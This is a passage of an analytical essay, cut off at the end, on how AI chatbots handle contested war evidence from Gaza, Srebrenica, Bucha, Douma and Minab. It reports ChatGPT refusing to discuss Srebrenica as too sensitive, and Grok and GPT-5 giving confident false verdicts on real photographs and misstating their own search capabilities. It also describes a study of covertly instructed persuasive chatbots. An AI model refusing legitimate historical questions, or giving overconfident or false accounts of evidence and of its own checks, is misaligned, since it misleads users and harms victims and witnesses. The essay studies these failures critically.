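Court judgments, news reports and forensic studies fill the search results on whether the killings in Srebrenica or Bucha happened, at least in widely spoken languages, so there is no void around the main question. But a void can open around a new detail. If a planted article names a film director who supposedly arranged the bodies in Bucha, a user who asks about that director may find only the article, because nobody has had time to refute it. A different kind of void exists in the first hours after an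 attack like the one in Minab.

Web search can therefore make chatbots' answers worse as well as better. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard found in 2025 that web search led chatbots to Russian sites whose names imitated those of real newspapers. In January 2026, 11 chatbots still repeated ten false claims in the news more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

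In the Armenian test, 11 of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions were about one story. In March 2026, fake videos showed two Western rock musicians criticizing Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, and fact-checkers exposed them. Months later, Hovhannisyan and colleagues asked the chatbots neutrally whether internationally renowned artists had criticized him, and 11 of 24 answers wrongly said yes. Neutral questions about the other six stories produced one wrong answer out of 144. The chatbots did not simply repeat the fake videos. Claude named the singer Serj Tankian, and Gemini named a musician and an actress, but the researchers could find no such statements by any of them. The question about artists is harder to mark than the rest, because one genuine critical remark by any famous artist would make "yes" correct.

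## How can a chatbot's wrong answer help a denial campaign?

On 24 July 2025 the French newspaper *Libération* ran a front-page photograph of an emaciated two-year-old boy from Gaza, taken the day before by Omar al-Qattaa of AFP. Grok misidentified the picture to X users as one from Yemen in 2016. Orsini and Mahieddine report that this error led people to accuse the paper of manipulation. *Libération*'s fact-checkers then had to show where the photograph came from.

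A chatbot's wrong answer can quickly become an accusation. Someone asks about a picture, the chatbot dismisses it, and other people post the answer as a neutral verdict. The publisher or the victim then has to prove that the picture is real, and any correction comes later. Reporters have observed all of these steps, but it is much less clear whether these steps make anyone disbelieve an atrocity.

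### From a question to an accusation

Journalists have recorded both the questions and the wrong answers. One user asked Grok whether the photograph of the girl at the Gaza food kitchen was from 2014, and whether the account that posted it was a propagandist. Grok said the photograph was from 2014 and added that the supposed misattribution fitted "propaganda tactics". Dirga notes that the account had captioned the picture correctly. The user's suspicious question can't fully explain the error, because another user simply asked Grok to identify the photograph and got much the same answer.

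Reposting of chatbots' wrong answers is also well documented, though nobody has counted it carefully. After Grok gave the wrong location for the pictures in Bernie Sanders's post, hundreds of people reposted its answer. Combs reports in *Incorrect Grok answers amid Gaza devastation show risks of blindly trusting AI* that they at first drowned out the users who had traced the pictures to Gaza. Atkinson found the answer on Facebook too. A screenshot on another site shows readers only one confident reply, so they can't see that Grok gave other people different answers.

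A chatbot's answer presumably appeals to campaigners because it seems to come from neither side. Grok told users who objected that it was "committed to facts, not any agenda". Readers may give such answers extra weight, but this is only an inference. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which warnings that cited AI were among the least effective at stopping people from sharing misinformation. People may trust chatbots more now than they trusted "AI" in 2020.

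It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot started a false claim or only confirmed it. Helena Ferro Gouveia, a Portuguese foreign affairs analyst, wrote on X that another photograph of the boy on *Libération*'s front page was from Yemen. Lusa's *Starvation in Gaza driving misinformation on social media, press* (2025) reports that she said she had relied on a post by a journalist at the German newspaper *Bild*, and that Grok had also confirmed the claim. She gave no link to the post, and it appeared to Lusa that she had relied on Grok. If her account is right, a person made the mistake and Grok confirmed it.

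After the picture's origin was proven, Gouveia accepted that her source might have been wrong. She then shifted the accusation from the photograph to the photographer, suggesting that people investigate him because "he has jihad in his name", although Jihad is an ordinary Arabic given name.

The burden of proof also fell on a photographer in Tehran. On 1 March 2026, Erfan Kouchari, who worked for a state-affiliated Iranian news outlet, photographed the victims of an air strike in Niloofar Square. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes how an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist called the photographs "very likely all AI-generated". As proof, the user posted outputs from Gemini and ChatGPT along with coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly showed signs of forgery. Two experts said the heatmaps did not look like real forensic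 heatmaps, and one of them thought AI had made them.

Kouchari published his original photographs next to the edited versions and wrote that he knew even the raw files would not convince his accusers. He later deleted the post. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position, so independent evidence was available all along.

Corrections tend to come late. Grok's own correction about the girl at the food kitchen lasted little more than a day. AAP FactCheck published its article on 5 August 2025, nine days after the widely viewed post that had prompted some of the questions. Corrections also reach fewer people, according to anlen and Alimardani. Their clearest example involves an X account rather than a chatbot. In March 2026 the account misapplied forensic tests to claim that a New York Times photograph of a Tehran crowd was fabricated, and the thread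 drew more than 600,000 views. They give no comparable figure for the newspaper's reply, so the gap in reach is plausible but unmeasured.

The last step, from a false verdict to disbelief in the suffering itself, is an inference. DW reports that many people used Grok's answers to argue that hunger in Gaza was less serious than journalists had said, but many of them may have believed this already. Grok's errors were useful to people who wanted to deny the hunger. However, these reports do not identify a state or party that organized the reposting, so they do not prove that there was an organized campaign.

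### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron predicted the liar's dividend, and Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* through five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the report false, while others saw no reply.

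In one version of the reply, the politician stressed how hard it has become to know what is true. The researchers modelled this version partly on a remark by Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days." In the other version, the politician blamed opponents and tried to rally supporters.

The false claims worked against written reports, with the first version raising support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, and a rise of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of a typical group to higher than about 58% of it. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

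The claims mostly failed against video, with no significant effect in three of four tests. In the other test, just after the November 2022 elections, the rallying version raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. This is somewhat reassuring for people who film atrocities, but part of the difference between video and text may come from the wording. The politicians called the videos deepfakes, which implies deliberate forgery, but simply denied that the written stories were true. AI-generated video has also become far more convincing since 2022, and the experiments did not test still photographs, which is what Grok misplaced in Gaza.

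People can support a politician without believing him. Most of the experiments found no clear change in whether participants believed the scandal. In the last one, Schiff and colleagues asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words. Belief fell from 44% to 36% after one version of the reply and to 35% after the other, and more people said they were unsure. Trust in the media did not fall, although it was already low.

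In one experiment, claiming misinformation did 0.06 standard deviations better than a plain denial, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So a liar may gain little more by saying "fake" than by saying "I never said it".

An embarrassing remark is very different from a massacre, and a politician defending himself obviously has an interest in the outcome. A chatbot seems to have none, so its dismissal could do more damage than the politician's, but we can't determine from the experiments whether it does.

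### When the fact check is wrong

No published study seems to measure how a chatbot's dismissal of an atrocity changes people's belief that it happened. The closest substitute is an experiment with political headlines. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed Americans true and false headlines with fact checks by ChatGPT. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. Overall, ChatGPT's fact checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, but fact checks by humans did.

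*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses the data and gives more detail. The chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, identified 90% of the false headlines, but it labeled 20% of the true ones false and gave an uncertain answer on another 65%. There were only 20 true headlines, so the finding about wrongly rejected ones is based on only four. The model is also very old now. Still, this is direct evidence that a chatbot wrongly calling a true claim false can make people doubt it.

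A wrong verdict may do more harm when it comes with reasons. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged headlines after reading deliberately deceptive AI explanations. Their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than with no feedback, and they believed true headlines less and false ones more. Grok was probably not trying to deceive anyone when it credited a picture to a photographer who had not taken it and gave a date, but its answer similarly gave readers a false verdict with specific reasons.

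Exposure to fakes might also lower trust in real war footage, even without a chatbot. The evidence is indirect and concerns news articles and headlines. The 2021 paper on fake news warnings cites earlier research in which general warnings about false news made people doubt true news as well. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a representative British sample rated an article as less accurate when it was labeled "AI-generated", though the label had limited wider effects. A blurred video of a bombed street might be easier to doubt than an article, or it might be harder, since Schiff and colleagues' participants were reluctant to doubt video.

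### How persuasive are chatbots?

Chatbots can be very persuasive when they have room to argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views on British policy by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

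Much of the AI's advantage came from giving more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Grok's answer about the pictures in Sanders's post was two sentences long. A user who argues with a chatbot may get a longer and more persuasive case, but most people who see a screenshot of Grok's answer get only those two sentences.

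Grok may also be one of the less persuasive chatbots. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people, and Grok was the least persuasive. But the models as a group were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Another fear is that a company or government could instruct a chatbot to spread doubt quietly and gradually. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something similar with 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Participants first used a specially built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version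 for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were roughly 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert version raised the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the topic. Even among those who heard its argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

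This is strong evidence against the idea that a few hidden instructions to a chatbot could persuade a population to stop believing in a massacre. It is weaker evidence against the risk that a chatbot misleads someone who asks it a question. The covert chatbot had trouble finding an opening, and a user who asks whether a photograph is real provides one. A short answer may still have little effect, because the covert chatbot's remarks were short (typically 54 words in a conversation, against 212 in the open one) and persuaded few people. The experiment tested opinions about economic policy, which may be easier or harder to change than a belief about whether children died.

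### The sceptics' case

Organized denial succeeded without chatbots. Bosnian Serb television needed only pictures of a plastic leg, and Russia's claims about Douma spread around the world more than four years before ChatGPT existed. In July 2025 Lusa found X accounts falsely claiming that a photograph of another starving child, Muhammad al-Matouq, was taken in Yemen, and did not trace that claim to a chatbot. Committed deniers would have found something else to post if Grok had answered correctly.

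Chatbots also correct falsehoods, and there is better evidence for this than for the harm. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. The leading Western chatbots reject the claim that Bucha was staged, so someone who asks one of them about it will probably come away better informed. If thousands of people do so for every person misled by a screenshot, chatbots could reduce denial overall, but nobody has measured the net effect.

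However, average accuracy matters less when people can choose which answers to circulate. Suppose that a chatbot wrongly dismisses a certain photograph in 5% of its answers. If *n* people ask about it separately, the chance that at least one of them gets a false dismissal is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If a chatbot answers a question about a real photograph wrongly 5% of the time, the chance that at least one person gets a wrong answer is about 64% when 20 people ask and about 92% when 50 ask. The 5% is invented, and the formula assumes that each answer is independent of the others. But a campaigner needs only one wrong answer to post and can ignore the correct ones. Defenders of the photograph can post correct answers too, but by then they are already arguing about whether it is real.

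The sceptics are probably right that chatbots create few new deniers. But a wrong answer gives people who already want an argument for denial one that is easy to get and looks impressive. It may also give undecided people an excuse to stop paying attention.

### Is an interval of doubt enough?

Alimardani and Rigot argue that lies made with AI can work even if nobody stays fooled, because they "only have to create an interval of doubt". By the time fact-checkers expose a fake or refute an accusation, disbelief has already begun to spread, and the truth reaches its audience "damaged". They accept that denial is an old strategy, but argue that states once had to seize footage or cut off networks to spread doubt on this scale, whereas now anyone with an AI model and a social media account can do it.

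Alimardani and Rigot's main case is Iran's killing of protesters in January 2026. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had footage, and some witnesses dared to photograph only the blood on the pavement. In April a pro-Israel commentator, Eyal Yakoby, posted an AI-generated picture of bloodstained streets in Tehran as though it showed the massacres. Fact-checkers exposed it as a fake. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this gave the government a discredited image to use against the real evidence, although they do not cite an official who used it that way.

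In April 2024, somebody used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, intending people to recognize the picture as fake. It then circulated as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

The third case, the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2020–22, also supports the sceptics. The Ethiopian government shut down communications, and opponents of a Tigrayan human rights defender, whom Alimardani and Rigot call Almaz, edited pictures and videos to discredit her. None of this required a chatbot. But the case shows that spreading doubt works best when witnesses cannot reply. This was also true in Iran, where the authorities had cut off nearly all internet access by the time the strike hit Niloofar Square.

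The experiments support part of the argument, since doubt does seem easier to produce than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but attempts to make them more confident failed. Schiff and colleagues likewise found that more people were unsure about the scandal after the politician called it fake.

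The claim that doubt outlasts a correction has weaker support. In a further experiment by Schiff and colleagues, fact-checking eliminated the liar's dividend, which suggests that corrections can work. But a correction can only help people who see it. If a false verdict reaches 100,000 people and a perfectly effective correction reaches a tenth of them, 90,000 remain misinformed. Alimardani and Rigot's argument therefore depends on how many people corrections reach and how quickly, which none of these experiments measured.

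The harm from a wrong answer also depends on what happens before it is corrected. A voter who doubts a photograph for a week and then learns the truth may have lost nothing. But in June 2025, fake emergency alerts circulated in Iran alongside real ones, and people had to decide whether a warning of an air strike was genuine. For them, an hour of doubt could be fatal, and a correction the next day would come too late. Decisions about aid or a ceasefire can also be urgent.

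Courts work more slowly, but doubt can be useful there too. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers commanders who might tell the International Criminal Court that AI had cloned their voice in a recording. According to the paper, such a claim can have procedural value even if it never persuades the judges. This is presumably because the other side has to spend time and money proving that the recording is authentic. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer might help start such a dispute, though it would be poor evidence.

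### Victims and witnesses

A few dozen accusers can make one person's life miserable, even if everyone else ignores them. *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) reports that Saeed Ismail, the young man in Gaza whose blanket had garbled English on it, kept posting proof that he existed, and people kept calling him fake. They thought scammers had invented him to collect donations, so he could lose money whenever a potential donor believed them. No chatbot started that accusation, but one that called his photograph AI-generated would have made it harder to rebut.

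The families of the children killed in Minab similarly had to defend their grief. Alimardani and Rigot describe them as caught between a government that used the deaths as propaganda and opponents who called the evidence fake. Both sides could hurt the families without persuading the wider public.

False accusations of forgery may also discourage people from recording the next atrocity. In January, a woman in Tehran, whom Alimardani and Rigot call Shahla, watched cleaning crews wash protesters' blood off the streets of her neighbourhood. She took no pictures because security forces were nearby. Fear of arrest was enough to stop her, and nobody has measured whether the prospect of being called a forger also deters witnesses. But someone deciding whether to risk arrest for a picture would reasonably want to know that people will believe it.

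## What rules for war evidence already exist for investigators and for AI systems?

Investigators who cannot reach the site of an atrocity often have to work from pictures that strangers have posted online. The main guide to this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) produced with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers *open-source* evidence, meaning anything publicly available, such as social media posts and satellite images. OHCHR issued the final edition in 2022.

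AI companies also publish rules for how their models should answer. These rules cover viewpoints at length but include very little about how to check a photograph.

### Checking one photograph

An investigator who wants to check the picture of the Minab graves that Araghchi posted should first save it, because posts can disappear, and graphic ones with the most value as evidence are among the most likely to. OHCHR's minimum standard for evidence in court is to save the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. Investigators should also save the image file and record its *hash*, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing one pixel changes the code, so a matching hash shows that the file is still the one the investigator saved, but not that the picture was genuine when it was posted.

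The investigator then looks for the source. The foreign minister probably didn't take the aerial photograph himself, so his post is unlikely to be the original. OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online", because an earlier copy may have been shared in private messages or deleted. If the investigator identifies the photographer, that person's older posts may show whether they were in Minab and who pays them. If not, there are other ways to authenticate the picture.

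A reverse image search is much better at showing that a picture is old than at showing that it is new. PolitiFact (2026) describes a photograph of armed men that an X user posted during the Iran war, claiming it showed Lebanese and Hezbollah forces capturing towns in northern Israel. Reuters had uploaded the photograph, taken at a Hezbollah military exercise, in May 2023, so it could not show events in the Iran war. Finding no earlier copy of the graves picture would be only mild evidence that it is new, because no search engine has indexed everything.

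A picture's original file may record when and where it was taken, but social networks usually strip out this *metadata*. When it is missing, OHCHR tells investigators to verify the picture some other way. To check the location, they compare fixed features such as walls, paths and buildings with maps and satellite images, as Alt News did with Minab's cemetery. OHCHR urges special caution about identifying people from their features, which usually takes a trained specialist. Grok tried to identify someone this way when it gave Mariam Dawwas, the girl photographed in Gaza City, the name of a child from Yemen.

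Shadows can help with the date. An object of height *h* casts a shadow of length

*h* / tan *a*,

where *a* is the sun's angle above the horizon. At midday in Minab on 2 March the sun stands at about 56 degrees, so an excavator three metres tall casts a shadow of about two metres. But the midday sun returns to that height in October, and it does so every year. Shadows could therefore expose a false time of day or season, but they could not answer someone who says that the picture dates from the pandemic. For that the investigator needs something that changed, such as a satellite image from the week before in which the ground is still unbroken.

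The next step is corroboration. Reuters carried the graves photograph on 2 March, which corroborates the photograph if Reuters checked it or had its own photographer there. If Reuters only passed on the Iranian government's copy, the two copies count as one source. OHCHR lists this problem, *circular reporting*, among the common traps of online evidence.

Finally, the investigator writes the finding. OHCHR asks for neutral language, enough detail about the method for someone else to repeat the work, any contrary evidence, and a note of the gaps. A finding in that style might be: "The photograph shows newly dug graves at Minab's cemetery and was online by 2 March 2026. The photographer is unknown." It would leave out how many children died and who fired the missile, because the photograph can't establish either.

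### Which steps a chatbot can do

A chatbot can do more with war evidence if the company has connected its model to tools that do more than read search results. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that by June 2025 its o3-pro model could search the web, analyze files, interpret images and run code.

| Step | What a chatbot with web search can do |
|---|---|
| Save the post and its hash | Can calculate a hash if it can run code, but can't vouch for what happened to the file earlier |
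| Find the earliest copy | Only with a real reverse image search; searching for a description in words is a poor substitute |
| Assess the source | Can read public posts and profiles that the search returns; can't question the photographer |
| Read the metadata | Can do so with suitable software, if the user has the original file |
| Find the location | Can suggest places from signs, buildings and landscape; needs maps or satellite images to confirm one |
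| Find the date | Can do the shadow arithmetic; often needs dated satellite images to fix the year |
| Corroborate | Can find other reports, but has to check that they are not copies of each other |
| Word the finding | Can do this in every case |

The last row matters most, because admitting that nobody has confirmed a location requires no tools. Grok called the Gaza food-kitchen photograph "confirmed as a Yazidi girl". A better search might have prevented this mistake, but so might a more cautious word than "confirmed".

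Several chatbots handle the Bucha staging claim well, and one used visual clues to correctly place a photograph of the Valencia floods, so PolitiFact goes too far when it tells readers that chatbots have "no real ability to discern accuracy". Tal Hagin, the investigator who traced the altered photograph from Al Shifa Hospital, gives PolitiFact more useful advice, which is to open the sources a chatbot cites and never rely on its summary alone.

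### Content credentials and watermarks

Some pictures have a *content credential* attached, which is a signed record of the camera or software that made the file and the edits that followed. The signature is cryptographic, so a valid one shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the caption is true, because a camera can also sign a photograph of a staged scene.

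A *watermark* is a pattern hidden in the image itself. SynthID, for example, is invisible to the eye, but Google's software can detect it. In March, PolitiFact described it as a mark on images from Google's tools and advised readers to upload a doubtful picture to Gemini and ask whether it contained SynthID. This is better than asking whether the picture looks fake, which encourages the model to guess.

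A few months later, the same watermark exposed a fake image made with another company's software. Before Iran's first match at the 2026 World Cup, thousands of people shared an image of an Iranian footballer holding up a pink backpack on the pitch, supposedly in tribute to the children of Minab. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* reports that the image contained a SynthID watermark showing it was "generated with OpenAI tools". The charity also compared it with real photographs of the team's five matches that year, and neither the kit nor the scene matched.

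But Iran's players did hold up school bags for the dead of Minab, and genuine photographs from March show them doing it. As with the fake funeral picture, showing that the image is fake is not evidence that the event didn't happen.

Finding no watermark is only weak evidence that a picture is authentic. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of fakes carry a mark that software can still read and that no authentic picture does. If a picture has a 50% chance of being fake before the check, finding no mark lowers that chance to 37.5%. The true share of fakes with readable marks depends on which tools forgers use and how badly copying has damaged the marks.

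A missing content credential shows even less. Many cameras and phones don't add one, and taking a screenshot creates a new file without it. Someone who films a killing in a country where guards search phones also has a good reason to remove anything that could identify the device. A rule that treated pictures without credentials as suspect would penalize witnesses who took great risks to record them.

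### OpenAI's rules on facts and opinions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 separates factual questions from moral ones. A model asked whether the Earth is flat should rely on evidence from reliable sources. If the question is whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side. Fundamental human rights violations are an exception, so a model asked whether genocide is justified should clearly state that it is wrong.

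So OpenAI distinguishes a contested value from a documented fact that somebody disputes. But its example, the claim that the Earth is flat, is an easy one because no government promotes it. Whether the killings at Srebrenica were genocide is harder to classify. The answer depends on a legal finding about intent, so the question fits neither with moral questions like euthanasia nor with plain matters of observation.

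On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI tells models to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". In most of science, well-supported views are also widely accepted, but organized denial can gain acceptance without good evidence. In Republika Srpska, denial of the genocide has the governing politicians' support but very little evidence. A model that weighted views by acceptance would give the deniers a lot of space, while one that weighted them by evidence would mention them mainly to explain why they are wrong. OpenAI's emphasis on reliable sources favours weighting by evidence, but the quoted instruction doesn't rank the two criteria.

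OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no "valid opposing perspective". Its examples are again easy ones, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. In the same passage, OpenAI calls it "acceptable" to explain that a theory has no factual support, which permits a plain answer about Bucha but doesn't clearly require one.

Its example about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre is more useful. A good answer calls the event a massacre and adds that China censors discussion of it. Refusing to answer or giving a bland history of the square that leaves out the killings breaks the rules. Under these rules, ChatGPT should not have told Ema Ramić in 2024 that Srebrenica was too sensitive to discuss.

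OpenAI treats requests to argue one side differently. It wants its models to write from "any point of an opinion spectrum", and its example is an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer makes the argument but first mentions that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. An essay praising Mladić as a hero would likewise have to mention the murders first. The rule concerns opinions, though, so the example doesn't settle what a model should do when asked for a speech falsely claiming that nobody died at Srebrenica.

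Companies that build their own chatbots on OpenAI's models can also override the default of objectivity, and their users may not know. OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover a political party's newspaper that builds a chatbot on the same model, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception.

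### Uncertainty and false premises

OpenAI ranks its rules by how easily someone can override them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists avoiding factual errors as a "user-level" rule in the February 2025 version and expressing uncertainty as only a "guideline". OpenAI explains that a user must explicitly ask to change a user-level rule, whereas context alone can shift a guideline. That order seems backwards for a new war photograph, where an honest answer may consist mostly of uncertainty. A user who impatiently demands a yes or no could make the model sound surer without asking it to drop its caveats.

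OpenAI has revised the document several times since then. On 18 August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A question about who hired the actors in Bucha, for example, contains a false premise, and GPT-5's claim that a "thorough reverse search" had failed to find a Reuters photograph of Gaza was at least partly a claim about its own capabilities.

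### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses false balance more directly. It calls for balance where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, but says this does not excuse false balance where the evidence is clear. It also says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than the evidence supports, even if that conflicts with an official body's position. This is a sensible safeguard when a parliament votes to disown its own findings, but it could also lead a model to second-guess a court. The rule is too general to determine which official bodies have earned trust on a particular massacre.

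xAI's published instructions for Grok in the summer of 2025 told it to seek sources on all sides of controversial questions and to treat the media's subjective viewpoints as biased. OHCHR gives investigators advice that sounds similar, telling them to vary their search terms and use several search engines. But its purpose is to counter the biases of search engines, and investigators are supposed to examine the motives of every source, including governments and armed groups. Singling out the media is a poor rule for war evidence, because news agencies take many of the photographs. And the date and place of a photograph are not a viewpoint.

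### Do models follow the rules?

A published rule is evidence of what a company wants its models to do, but the models may not always follow it. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", partly because the document describes behaviour that OpenAI is still training them towards.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published the same day, reported how often OpenAI's models complied with the document. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 test prompts with the help of AI models, covering 225 points in the document. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking then graded each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, complied in 87%.

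Most of the points behind the 87% have nothing to do with history or war, and there are fewer than three prompts for each point, so the figure does not show how often answers about Srebrenica are right. Guo and Wolfe used simple everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, and they warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. A model from the same company graded the answers, though people checked the grading instructions against sample answers they had labelled themselves.

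The public test also contains no images, so the published scores don't measure whether a model shown a new photograph from Gaza or Minab will admit that it doesn't know where the picture was taken. Guo and Wolfe say OpenAI measures its models' behaviour with images internally.

### Two kinds of objectivity

Investigators and AI companies both ask for objectivity, but they don't mean quite the same thing. OHCHR tells investigators to start with several working hypotheses and favour none of them. They then test each one, and a hypothesis that fails gets no further space, however many people believe it. At Douma, the OPCW tested the claim that the attack was staged by looking for the chemicals that bleach would have left behind. For OpenAI, objectivity also involves representing significant views fairly. That works well for an argument about taxes, but it includes no test for ruling a view out.

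The comparison is a little unfair to chatbots, because war crimes investigators may spend years on a case and someone asking about a picture on a phone doesn't need a chain of custody. Even OHCHR accepts a simple screenshot when the material is only for internal use. The protocol and the Model Spec also describe what investigators and ChatGPT should do, which doesn't prove that they do it.

A chatbot's mistakes are harder to correct than an investigator's, because a correction the chatbot makes in one conversation applies only to that conversation. OHCHR expects investigators to correct an error or report it to people who can limit the harm, ideally through a standing procedure.

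None of the developers' rules described above is specifically about war images. The general rules still apply to a new photograph, but the most important one, to use reliable sources, is of little help in the first hours after an attack, when there may be none. An investigator can at least report which checks are complete and which are not. Companies have so far given chatbots little guidance on how to do something similar in a few sentences.

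## How should an AI answer questions about contested war evidence?

The seven proposed rules below are for short answers, often to someone who only wants a yes or no. Each comes from a particular case, and nobody has tested them as a set.

### Seven proposed rules

1. *Answer authenticity, occurrence and responsibility separately.* In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians lining up and cheering at a food site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a group backed by the United States and Israel. Many people called it AI-generated, but the forensics expert Hany Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot conclude that the footage was real and the message attached to it was propaganda. Neither "real" nor "fake" would have been an adequate answer.

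2. *Name another origin for an image only after finding the matching original.* When Full Fact asked about a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia, Grok said it showed people trying to leave Crimea. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it came from the Burning Man festival in Nevada in September 2023. A match means the same picture, or another view of the same scene, at a link the user can open.

3. *Say "I cannot verify this image" without casting doubt on the event.* Grok went from misplacing the video of the bombed school in Minab to denying that anyone had bombed it. Whether the strike happened needed its own answer, based on other evidence.

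4. *State a finding with the body that made it and its standard of proof.* Oñate told the Security Council that his Douma team had reached its conclusions on "reasonable grounds" and was not a judicial body. Without those details, people can inflate the finding into a conviction or shrink it into an allegation.

5. *Report a denial together with what testing found.* Grok did this well in Samokhodskyi's audit, when he asked who had shot down flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. It mentioned Russia's claim that a Ukrainian missile was responsible, then explained that investigators had found no Ukrainian launcher of that type operating in the area.

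6. *Apply one standard whoever is accused, in every language.* In the same audit, DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it called Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup".

7. *Date the answer and correct errors openly.* In March The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the dead at Minab at 175 or more, and in April the local prosecutor's count was 156. A reader who sees either number without a date may take the difference for a lie. An open correction names the earlier mistake, because somebody may already have posted it. Grok did not do this when it changed its answers about the school video.

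### Five questions, with poor and better answers

Someone who asks whether the Douma attack was staged might read: "The OPCW blames Syria for a chlorine attack, while Russia and Syria say rebels staged it. Some OPCW employees also disagreed with the official conclusions, so the truth remains disputed." Everything up to the last clause is accurate. The answer is still poor, because it leaves out that investigators tested the claim of staging. A better answer would be:

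> No. In 2023 investigators from the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma and that the gas killed 43 people. Russia and Syria say rebels staged the attack. The investigators tested that claim and found chemical traces that bleach and pesticide don't explain, and damage that fits a fall of more than 100 metres. Two OPCW employees disputed parts of the evidence, and some disagreement remains about the victims' symptoms. The investigators were not a court and did not rule on any individual's guilt.

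The opening "no" is firmer than "reasonable grounds to believe". It seems justified because the physical evidence for a chlorine attack from the air goes well beyond that minimum. A user may then ask what evidence Russia offered. Oñate reported that his team wrote to Russia in January 2022 asking for any concrete information it had. Russia supplied no evidence and replied the next month that the team had no legal authority.

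The question of whether the Srebrenica death toll is exaggerated can go wrong in two directions. "Estimates range from 2,000 to 8,000 and historians still debate the figure" treats a denial as an estimate. "No, DNA has proved that 8,000 civilians were executed" is nearly as bad, because DNA can't show how anyone died. This version avoids both mistakes:

> No. By June 2026 the International Commission on Missing Persons had identified 7,023 people, nearly all by DNA, out of about 8,000 who went missing from Srebrenica and the nearby enclave of Žepa. Some of them died in fighting. In 2010 judges at the UN war crimes tribunal found that at least 5,336 identified people had been killed in the executions, and said the number could be as high as 7,826. The figure of 2,000 that some politicians use is close to the number of bodies experts had counted by 2001, before they had opened many of the graves.

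For the third question, imagine that a user uploads a photograph of a burning apartment block and writes that it shows an air strike an hour ago. One poor answer is that it "appears to be from Aleppo in 2016", and another is that it is real because news agencies have reported explosions in the city. If the chatbot has a reverse image search, it could instead answer:

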